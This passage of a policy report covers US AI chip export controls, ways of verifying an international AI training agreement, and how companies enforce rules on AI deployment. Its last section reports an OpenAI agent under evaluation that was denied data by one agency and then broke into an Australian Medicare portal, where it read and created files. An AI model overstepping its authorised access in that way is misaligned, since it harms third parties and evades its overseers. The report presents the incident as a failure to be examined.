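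BIS named seven companies in all, including Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex had lent Megaspeed money through Speedmatrix, which pledged its whole business as security, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. A check on Speedmatrix's owners alone could have missed Alibaba's interest because it came through a loan.

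BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion occurred. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to contest the listing.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending a blacklisting to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The omission could matter a great deal, since factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejects his reading and says nobody may lawfully export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed, wherever they are made. The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand also makes the footnote less important for shipments to these seven companies.

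Before it listed Megaspeed, BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Besides delaying Megaspeed's listing, the government held back those of the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The gap began in the month when President Trump met President Xi Jinping and discussed chip sales, which suggests that trade diplomacy played a part. Anyone who judges enforcement by the number of listings could easily mistake such a gap for good compliance.

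### Smuggling and the shortage of inspectors

Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The think tank CNAS had estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion. The high end of the range is more than ten times the low end, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of the scale of smuggling.

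Seizures and prosecutions establish a minimum number of smuggled chips, but they miss smuggling that goes undetected. To estimate the total, researchers can extrapolate from known cases, but those may be unusually large or careless. They can also compare the chips that enter a country with the electricity its data centres use. Suppose an operator has imported 10,000 H100s, which need about 14 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, but its site never draws more than 7 megawatts. Half of the chips may have gone elsewhere, or they may be waiting for customers. Inspectors could use such gaps to decide which sites to visit first.

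CNAS also reported in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer can't count every chip in the region, but can check a random sample. If a tenth of an operator's 10,000 chips are missing, checking 30 serial numbers at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^30). If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent. These figures assume that the officer chooses which chips to check and that the operator cannot borrow others for the visit. The host government must also let the officer in.

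### Approving sales to China

While BIS was trying to stop diversion, the US government was approving direct sales. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule let BIS consider licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

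Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so Tencent was approved to buy nearly 200 times as many H200s as a foreign data centre can rent to it without a licence.

Supporters of the policy can answer that a licence lets the government attach conditions and learn who has the chips, which it can't do when they are smuggled or bought through a shell company. The H200 is also less powerful than Nvidia's newest chips. But it is hard to persuade Malaysia that 758 rented chips endanger American security when Washington has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands.

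None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China, and in August it told US regulators that the Chinese government had restricted the purchases, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification uses technical means to check where a chip is after its sale. Nvidia's version is part of Fleet Intelligence, a program that a data centre installs on its servers. The program reads information from the chips and sends it to Nvidia, whose servers also measure how long the replies take. TechInformed describes the result as an approximate location, and Wccftech reports that it identifies the country.

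The method depends on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time puts the chip at most 100 kilometres from the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, because the nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

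A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. Data seldom travels in a straight line, and busy networks add delay. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, which includes southern China. The method also cannot distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait. It would be little use in Hanoi, about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, unless the replies were very fast.

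The check also needs proof that the right chip answered. A chip can sign its reply with a secret cryptographic key, so another machine near the server cannot answer for it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), only Nvidia's two latest generations of chips can do this. The older H100s and H200s can run the program but cannot provide the same proof.

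Nvidia launched its Fleet Intelligence tool as an optional service. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips but that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing to use it. Nvidia has not given a deadline.

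A smuggler can remove the program or disconnect the server from the internet, and Nvidia says it cannot switch the chips off remotely. The tool is therefore most useful as a warning that chips have stopped reporting. If 500 chips at a registered site do so, BIS has a reason to send its officer there. The tool gives no such warning about chips that a front company never registered.

Knowing a chip's location would not have closed the remote-access gap either, because a chip in Johor that a Chinese developer rents is still where its owner said it would be. To enforce the limit on rentals, BIS needs the operator's customer records as well as the chip's location.

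The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location verification for advanced chips. Its supporters have tried to attach it, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, the latest version would permanently end Chinese purchases and rentals of the most advanced chips. Such a ban would also settle much of the argument over BIS's authority.

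The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. At the start of December, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, and lawmakers were still negotiating the wording. The restrictions could still be dropped despite that support. A year earlier, a proposal to give American buyers priority for advanced chips was left out of the final defence bill after Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

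### China's response

China rejects the American claim to control goods by their origin. When the United States blacklisted more than 50 Chinese companies in March 2025, the foreign ministry called the move a serious violation of international law, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

China has also copied the American practice of regulating foreign companies' exports based on what the goods contain. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value, whereas the American content threshold is usually 25 per cent. China suspended the measure that November under a trade truce, but the announcement showed that a country with a strong position in another part of the supply chain can claim the same kind of authority.

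Complying with US chip rules can also expose operators to legal action in China. The Chinese government can freeze the assets of companies it sanctions, and Chinese firms can sue organisations that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A Singaporean operator that cuts off a Chinese tenant to satisfy BIS could therefore be sued in China. The risk is serious for operators with assets there, such as a data centre in Shanghai, but those with no assets or customers in China can ignore it.

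The main argument against tighter American controls, which Huang made to Congress, is that a ban on sales would push China to build its own chip industry and give companies such as Huawei a protected market. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. But China was already protecting that market when it restricted H200 purchases that the United States had approved. American sales can keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia only as long as Beijing allows them to buy.

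### When a host government helps

A host government is most likely to help when the conduct also breaks its own law. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore, so the prosecutors did not have to enforce an American rule. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for the re-export or transit of American AI chips, so its customs officers can also act under domestic law.

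Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Officials could then compare the two as described above. The disclosures would also help Malaysia plan its power supply, so it has a reason to collect them regardless of what the US government wants. They would not show who rents the chips unless Malaysia also asked about tenants.

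Host governments will probably cooperate more readily against smuggling than against remote-access rentals, which are the main target of the November rule. When a chip is smuggled out, the host country loses the investment and electricity sales that go with it, whereas a rented chip stays and earns money. Renting it to a Chinese company may also be legal under local law.

The United States has tried to change this calculation with threats. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or blacklistings. Suppose a host country earns $50 million a year from a doubtful operator and would lose $1 billion in investment if the United States punished it. The host can expect to gain from tolerating the operator as long as the chance of punishment is below 5 per cent a year. After a year in which BIS blacklisted nobody, the host's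 officials might reasonably have guessed that the chance was lower than that.

Rewards can also work. When BIS decides on licences for the five newly restricted countries, it considers each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has obtained more favourable terms, with a presumption of approval and an exemption for transactions among companies that the United States has approved in advance. Malaysia might do more to check its tenants if that brought it similar treatment.

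The exemption for American-owned recipients lets Microsoft receive new chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply and wait. This gives the United States more control, because a larger share of the region's chips will belong to companies it can give orders to directly. But the exemption also gives the Malaysian government a reason to see the rule as protection for American business, and to be less helpful when BIS asks to inspect a Malaysian company.

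## Checking compliance between rival governments

The United States can enforce its chip rules by threatening companies that want more chips. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has similar leverage over the other. Suppose the two agreed that no developer in either country would train a model with more than 10^26 operations. No court could make either government comply, so each would want to detect a violation early enough to respond.

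*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, assumes that a cheating state could spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and potentially billions more on deceiving inspectors.

### Declaring sites and chips

Each government would first declare its chip factories and its large data centres, listing each data centre's operator, power supply and number of chips of each type. Inspectors would then check that the declaration is correct, meaning the listed sites hold what the government declared, and complete, meaning the government left nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes these two tests from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

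Inspectors can confirm that a country's declaration of its chips is correct by visiting sites and checking serial numbers. To test whether the declaration is complete, they need to know how many chips the country should have, which means counting them at the factory. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at or near the leading edge in 2023, so a registry that tracks each chip from the factory is feasible.

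The chip count has to be accurate, though. Suppose a country is supposed to have chips equal to a million H100s. If inspectors' records are accurate to 1 per cent, 10,000 chips could be missing without anyone being able to prove it, and those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days. If the error is 5 per cent, 50,000 chips could be missing, and they could perform the same number of operations in 58 days.

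Many of the most important chip factories are in Taiwan. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that any AI agreement must consider how to address their location. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so even the wording of an inspector's permit to enter a TSMC plant could be contentious.

### Finding undeclared sites

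A hidden cluster of 32,000 H100s would draw about 45 megawatts and give off nearly all of it as heat. Satellites can detect the heat, electricity records can show the demand, and customs data can reveal unexplained chip imports. None of this evidence proves that anyone is training a model. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

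Inspectors would therefore need the right to visit a suspicious site that is not on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request such a visit, called a challenge inspection, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A request amounts to a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the government that made it is embarrassed and may have revealed what its spies can see. A yearly quota of visits that need no stated reason would make each one less of an accusation.

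### Examining declared chips without exposing secrets

The same chips can run a permitted job or a forbidden one. Inspectors therefore have to learn what declared chips are computing, but the host government will want to keep its developers' methods and any military work secret.

Software can already estimate from power use and network traffic whether a cluster is training a model. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the operator was not trying to disguise the cluster's activity.

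Two further methods would give stronger evidence. One is a meter on the chip that counts operations and resists tampering. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip holds an allowance that shrinks as it computes, and it stops working when the allowance runs out. The other is proof of training, which would work roughly as follows:

1. During training, the chips save copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals.
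2. The developer sends inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, but the developer cannot change the copy later without breaking the match.
3. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random.
4. The developer reruns them on a computer cluster that both sides trust, and inspectors check that each rerun ends where the record says it should.

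If a record has 1,000 intervals and 10 per cent are false, rerunning 20 intervals chosen at random has an 88 per cent chance of exposing at least one false one (1 − 0.9^20). This adds 2 per cent to the computation. But the check covers only runs that the developer recorded, so a meter is needed to show that the records account for all the work the chips did.

The draft treaty would also have inspectors verify that training code uses only techniques on an approved list. This would help against a developer who stays under the limit by using a more efficient method, but it requires access to the code, which may be what a developer most wants to protect.

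### The feasibility taxonomy

Ansari's paper of April 2026 sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), needing research and development, or speculative. It also judges how well each would suit domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by companies.

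| Task | Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips | Registry of chips | Near-term |
| Confirm declarations | Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Find undeclared sites | Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Examine declared chips | Software that recognises training | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Examine declared chips | Meter on the chip | Needs research |
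| Examine declared chips | Proof of training | Needs research |
| Respond to a breach | Off-switch built into the chip | Needs research |
| Authorise large runs | Joint control by several parties | Speculative |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become common enough. If work had started when the paper appeared, meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Governments have the leverage to require such meters because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to erode sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

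The mismatch is only partial. Ansari also considers inspections and power monitoring well suited to a treaty, and both are available now. Two rivals could begin to verify how many chips each has and where they are, but the serious gap is in verifying what the chips do. Ansari's ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, made without an expert panel or knowledge of classified projects.

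A government that has a chip in its own laboratory can defeat any meter on it. Ansari argues that meters do not need to withstand such an attack, because opening and altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical and would leave marks that inspectors could find. A more serious danger is that a government secretly adds a flaw during design or manufacturing, since every chip in the production run would then have it.

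### Neighbours inspecting each other: Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had a uranium enrichment programme developed in secret, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their presidents began visiting each other's enrichment plants in 1987. In 1991 the two countries created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

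Through ABACC, Brazilian and Argentine inspectors check nuclear sites in each other's countries. ABACC has had roughly 100 inspectors, about half from each country, who have typically carried out around 100 inspections a year at some 70 installations. Most work for their own country's nuclear bodies and join ABACC for particular missions, so each side's inspectors understand the technology. The IAEA also inspects the sites under a four-way agreement, which gives both countries and outsiders a second check.

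In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect the machines' design. Under a compromise, Brazil kept the centrifuges behind panels while inspectors checked the pipes and the uranium going in and out. Data centre inspectors could similarly count chips and measure power use and network traffic without reading the model's parameters.

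Argentina and Brazil were much easier partners than the United States and China would be. Both had recently returned to civilian rule, neither had nuclear weapons, and they had not fought each other since 1852.

### Counted missiles: the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union offer a closer parallel to the present case. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles and the sites that held them, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

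Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Inspectors announced their arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after they had landed. The host then had nine hours to take them there.

This quota would give weak protection against a short training run. If a country declared 100 data centres and accepted 20 random visits a year, inspectors would make about five visits in 90 days and have only a 5 per cent chance of reaching the one site breaking the limit. A host can also stop a program in minutes, but it cannot easily remove a missile base overnight. Meters or sealed records would have to cover the time between visits.

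The treaty's permanent posts at factories are a more useful model. For almost 13 years, American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by X-raying part of the missile, without seeing the whole design. Inspectors at the gate of a chip factory could count chips in much the same way.

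### Where chips differ from missiles and uranium

The INF Treaty banned a type of missile, so finding a single one would have proved a breach. A training limit restricts how people use chips that remain legal, the same chips that hospitals and banks use. There are also millions of these chips, compared with a few thousand missiles.

Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that border guards can detect, but chips do not. The amount of material needed for a weapon is also fairly stable, and the IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. By contrast, the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Finally, a government that breaks a training limit ends up with a model it can copy like any other file, so inspectors who seal the data centre afterwards cannot be sure they have found every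 copy.

### Requiring several governments to approve a run

Governments could make large runs impossible to start without approval from enough of them, instead of looking for forbidden runs afterwards. Each government would hold a secret digital key. A developer would submit its plan, each government that approved would sign it with its key, and the chips would start only after receiving enough signatures. Sastry and colleagues compare this with the locks on American nuclear weapons, which more than one authorised person must open. Ansari rates the idea as speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

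The main choice is how many governments must sign before a run can start. If all of them must, any one can block a run because it sees a danger or wants a trade concession, or can block it by not answering. Sastry and colleagues warn that this gives each veto holder great power. If a majority is enough, a group of allies can approve its own runs over a rival's objections, and the rival loses the protection that made the agreement worth joining.

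Suppose five governments vote. Each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of harmless runs and wrongly approves 20 per cent of dangerous ones.

| Signatures needed | Harmless runs blocked | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One government decides alone | 10% | 20% |
| All five | 41% | 0.03% |
| Any three, all voting independently | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Any three, but three allies always vote together | 10% | 20% |

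Majority voting looks like a good compromise in the third row, but that result depends on the governments judging separately. If three of the five always vote together, the other two cannot affect the outcome. If only the United States and China are in the agreement, a majority requires both, so each has a veto unless they admit other members that both trust.

Governments could require unanimity only for the very largest runs and let a majority decide the rest. They would also have to agree on a default for when they deadlock. If permission lapses, the most reluctant government effectively decides for everyone, whereas if it continues, the most permissive one does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a baseline set of rules to fall back on.

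Voters would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and its developer might regard those details as trade secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips whose rules change only when key states or a large majority sign the update, but it concedes that a state able to make chips could gradually leave the system by producing ones without the lock.

### Responding to a breach, and whether cheating pays

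*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does not cover enforcement. Under the draft treaty, a government that discovers a forbidden run must report it to the treaty's technical body and halt it. That works when a company has broken the limit without its government's knowledge. If the government itself ordered the run, the other side can demand an explanation and an inspection, cut off chips, or resume its own training.

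These steps can take years. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, under which inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied it, and the United States did not withdraw until 2019. A secret AI project would finish in far less time.

Sceptics think governments would be too tempted to cheat. Suppose a successful secret run is worth three times what a government would lose if its rival caught it in time. The government then expects to gain by cheating unless the chance of being caught in time is above 75 per cent. If the rival has 12 months to catch the run, reaching that threshold requires an 11 per cent chance of detection each month. The required monthly chance rises to 21 per cent with six months and 37 per cent with three.

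*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time a country would need to catch up in secret shrinks during a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause the development of more capable models. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because most of its earlier progress came from ideas that spread from the leader, and a paused leader produces fewer of them. But both countries keep adding chips, and total compute doubles every six months, so two years into the pause the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

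As cheating gets faster, the agreement needs more monitoring, which eventually costs more than a government gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. If both sides also carry out verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. Gan tests the model against a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a US-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these periods.

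The figures in months are not forecasts, because they depend on payoffs that Gan assumed. The finding that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate is more reliable. A limit on new chips would therefore slow the rise in difficulty, but it would also be much more expensive, because the same chips serve paying customers. The model also provides a counterexample to the claim that cheating is always advantageous. Both countries can prefer to keep the agreement as long as each can detect a secret run in time and would gain by restarting its own work. A race remains possible in the model if each country expects the other to race.

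Another objection is that efficiency gains will make any fixed limit useless. If better algorithms halve the computation needed each year, after three years a model that once took 32,000 H100s for 90 days would take 4,000. Those chips would draw less than 6 megawatts instead of 45, which is far easier to hide. Ansari cites Mueller, who goes further and argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that controlling it would mean controlling nearly all computing infrastructure.

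Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency helps the largest developers as well. A given ability takes less computation over time, but as long as more computation still produces better models, the most capable ones will need huge clusters, which few organisations can build. This is a good answer for two governments that mainly fear falling behind each other, but a poor one if they fear a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, because they would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered many ordinary users.

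A third worry is that the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country's security. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is rare. The panels at Resende and the partial X-rays at Votkinsk show that inspectors can sometimes learn enough without seeing everything. Ansari rates the equivalent methods for AI training as needing research.

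### Where the US-Chinese talks stand

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and adds that the two sides would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

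In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said minimal safeguards would be good but that the two had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

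The most specific commitment concerns weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed not to begin any major military operation without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The article also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

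None of these announcements limits training or provides for declarations or inspections. The alert channel is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting strategic weapons. The channel could still be useful, because a government that detects a suspicious training run needs a way to contact the other government before it retaliates.

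The two governments still disagree over chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the remote-access rule that the US Commerce Department issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

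## Using companies to enforce rules on AI deployment

A developer in California can run a model in an Irish data centre and serve customers in Kenya, Brazil and Japan. Each country's government has authority over its own residents but cannot see the whole service. The company can see it because it runs the accounts, the logs and the model, and it can change what the model does in every country with one update. To enforce the identity rule, a government therefore usually has to rely on the deployer, or on the operator whose machines the deployer rents.

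Governments have long used airlines to check passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and banks to keep records on their customers and block suspicious payments. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that companies that rent out computing power could similarly help enforce rules on AI.

### Four roles for cloud providers

The paper proposes that these companies secure systems, keep records, verify customers and enforce rules. Governments and companies have taken up the four roles unevenly:

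| Role | What the provider does | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft and attack | EU cybersecurity law covers cloud providers; the AI Act makes developers protect the largest models | Routine |
| Record keeper | Records who used how much computing power | A US plan covering foreign customers stalled | Billing records and short-term logs |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and what they run | US export rules require some customer checks | Identity checks for some services; few checks on the work itself |
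| Enforcer | Refuses or cuts off customers who break rules | Sanctions and export controls | Companies suspend accounts under their own terms |

Heim and colleagues think providers could do most of this with the billing and hardware records they already keep. But a provider would need access to a customer's code and data to learn what data the customer trained on or whether it had run a required safety test.

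Record keeping came close to becoming a legal duty in the United States. The 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained very capable models. The department proposed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Heim and colleagues had warned that customers could move to providers in countries without such duties unless several governments adopted them together.

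Their definition of a compute provider excludes companies that only sell access to a finished model, although they think the same roles could help there. The identity rule mainly applies to those companies, so the proposal needs some adapting to fit deployment.

### Controls at the time of use

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) classifies 20 controls on running models. It rates 15 as "currently deployable", two as near-term, two as needing research and one as speculative. The ratings are based mainly on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. "Currently deployable" means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, even if nobody has shown that it works against someone determined to evade it.

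Ansari therefore also judged each control against different adversaries. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with a state's resources. If a state runs the service itself, none is adequate. Nearly all the controls rely on the company running the model to follow the rules willingly and report honestly.

One of the 15 deployable controls keeps processing inside a chosen territory. All four companies offer some version of it, but Anthropic's own setting offered only two choices, the United States or anywhere in the world. An Australian regulator could not use that setting to keep processing in Australia, though customers can choose from more locations if they use the same models through a cloud company. The logs record where a request entered the system and where the company routed it, but they don't prove which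 chip did the work.

Keeping the processing at home gives the local government machines it can inspect, but American law still applies to an American provider. Governments can gain more independence by choosing a different kind of cloud. Meinhardt and colleagues describe services that a local company runs on American technology, such as France's S3NS, which is controlled by the defence group Thales and uses Google's cloud software. They also describe fully disconnected clouds for defence and other sensitive work. However, a developer cannot suspend a dangerous user on a system it cannot reach, so the local government has to do the monitoring itself.

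Companies can also block users by country, usually inferring a user's location from the network address and sometimes from a phone number or payment card. A block stops casual users and prevents the company from signing contracts with local businesses. It does much less against people who use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. When Britain began enforcing age checks on pornography sites in July 2025, Proton VPN reported that hourly sign-ups there rose by more than 1,400 per cent. That figure shows how quickly people looked for a way round the checks, but it doesn't measure what share of users found one.

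Professional attackers have even less trouble getting around country blocks. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, yet in November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic says it noticed suspicious activity and closed the accounts. If that is right, monitoring users' activity worked better than blocking their country, although the attackers had already broken into a few targets.

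### When two governments give opposite orders

Suppose a provider has 40 million users in country A and 20 million in country B. Country A adopts the identity rule for help with engineering viruses. Country B has a privacy law that bars online services from collecting identity documents.

The provider could follow each country's law within that country, checking documents in A and offering the same help without checks in B. But if 2 per cent of the users in A connect through B, 800,000 people can get the help unchecked. How well A's rule works then depends on how well the provider can detect these users.

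The provider could instead apply the stricter rule everywhere. Checking everyone's documents would break B's law, so the provider would have to withdraw the capability from all 60 million users. If one user in 10,000 has a legitimate need for it, such as vaccine research, 6,000 people would lose a useful tool.

X took both approaches in January 2026, after its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. The company said it would stop all users worldwide from using Grok on X to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It said it would block users from generating new images of that kind only in countries where such images were illegal.

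The third option is to withdraw from one of the countries, as OpenAI did when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. Suppose each user in B brings in $20 a year and a quarter of that is profit, so the provider makes a profit of $100 million a year there. If B can fine it 7 per cent of its $5 billion worldwide turnover, one $350 million fine every three years would exceed that profit, and leaving would be cheaper. Withdrawal removes the conflict for the company, but B's residents may move to a rival that makes no checks.

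In this example, the best answer combines two of these approaches. The provider can check documents in A and switch off only the virus-engineering help in B. It then obeys both laws, and a user in A gains nothing by connecting through B. The only legitimate users who lose access are the 2,000 or so in B. The two orders would conflict if B also required the provider to offer every feature available elsewhere. The provider would then have to break one law or leave.

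Governments can write rules that companies can follow even in countries that forbid checks on users. A rule against offering an AI service to unchecked users lets a company comply by not offering the service in those countries, while a rule that requires checks on every user in the world leaves it no way to comply there.

### What Australia obtained from OpenAI

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer by itself, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was evaluating the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages released to parliament:

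| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
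| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health portal did little direct harm. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But the government had not noticed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

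Australia got a good deal of cooperation once it knew. OpenAI described the flaw, offered supporting evidence and held discussions with officials, who then compared its account with their own logs. Kwon flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. The company also promised to notify victims at once, even if its information was incomplete. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

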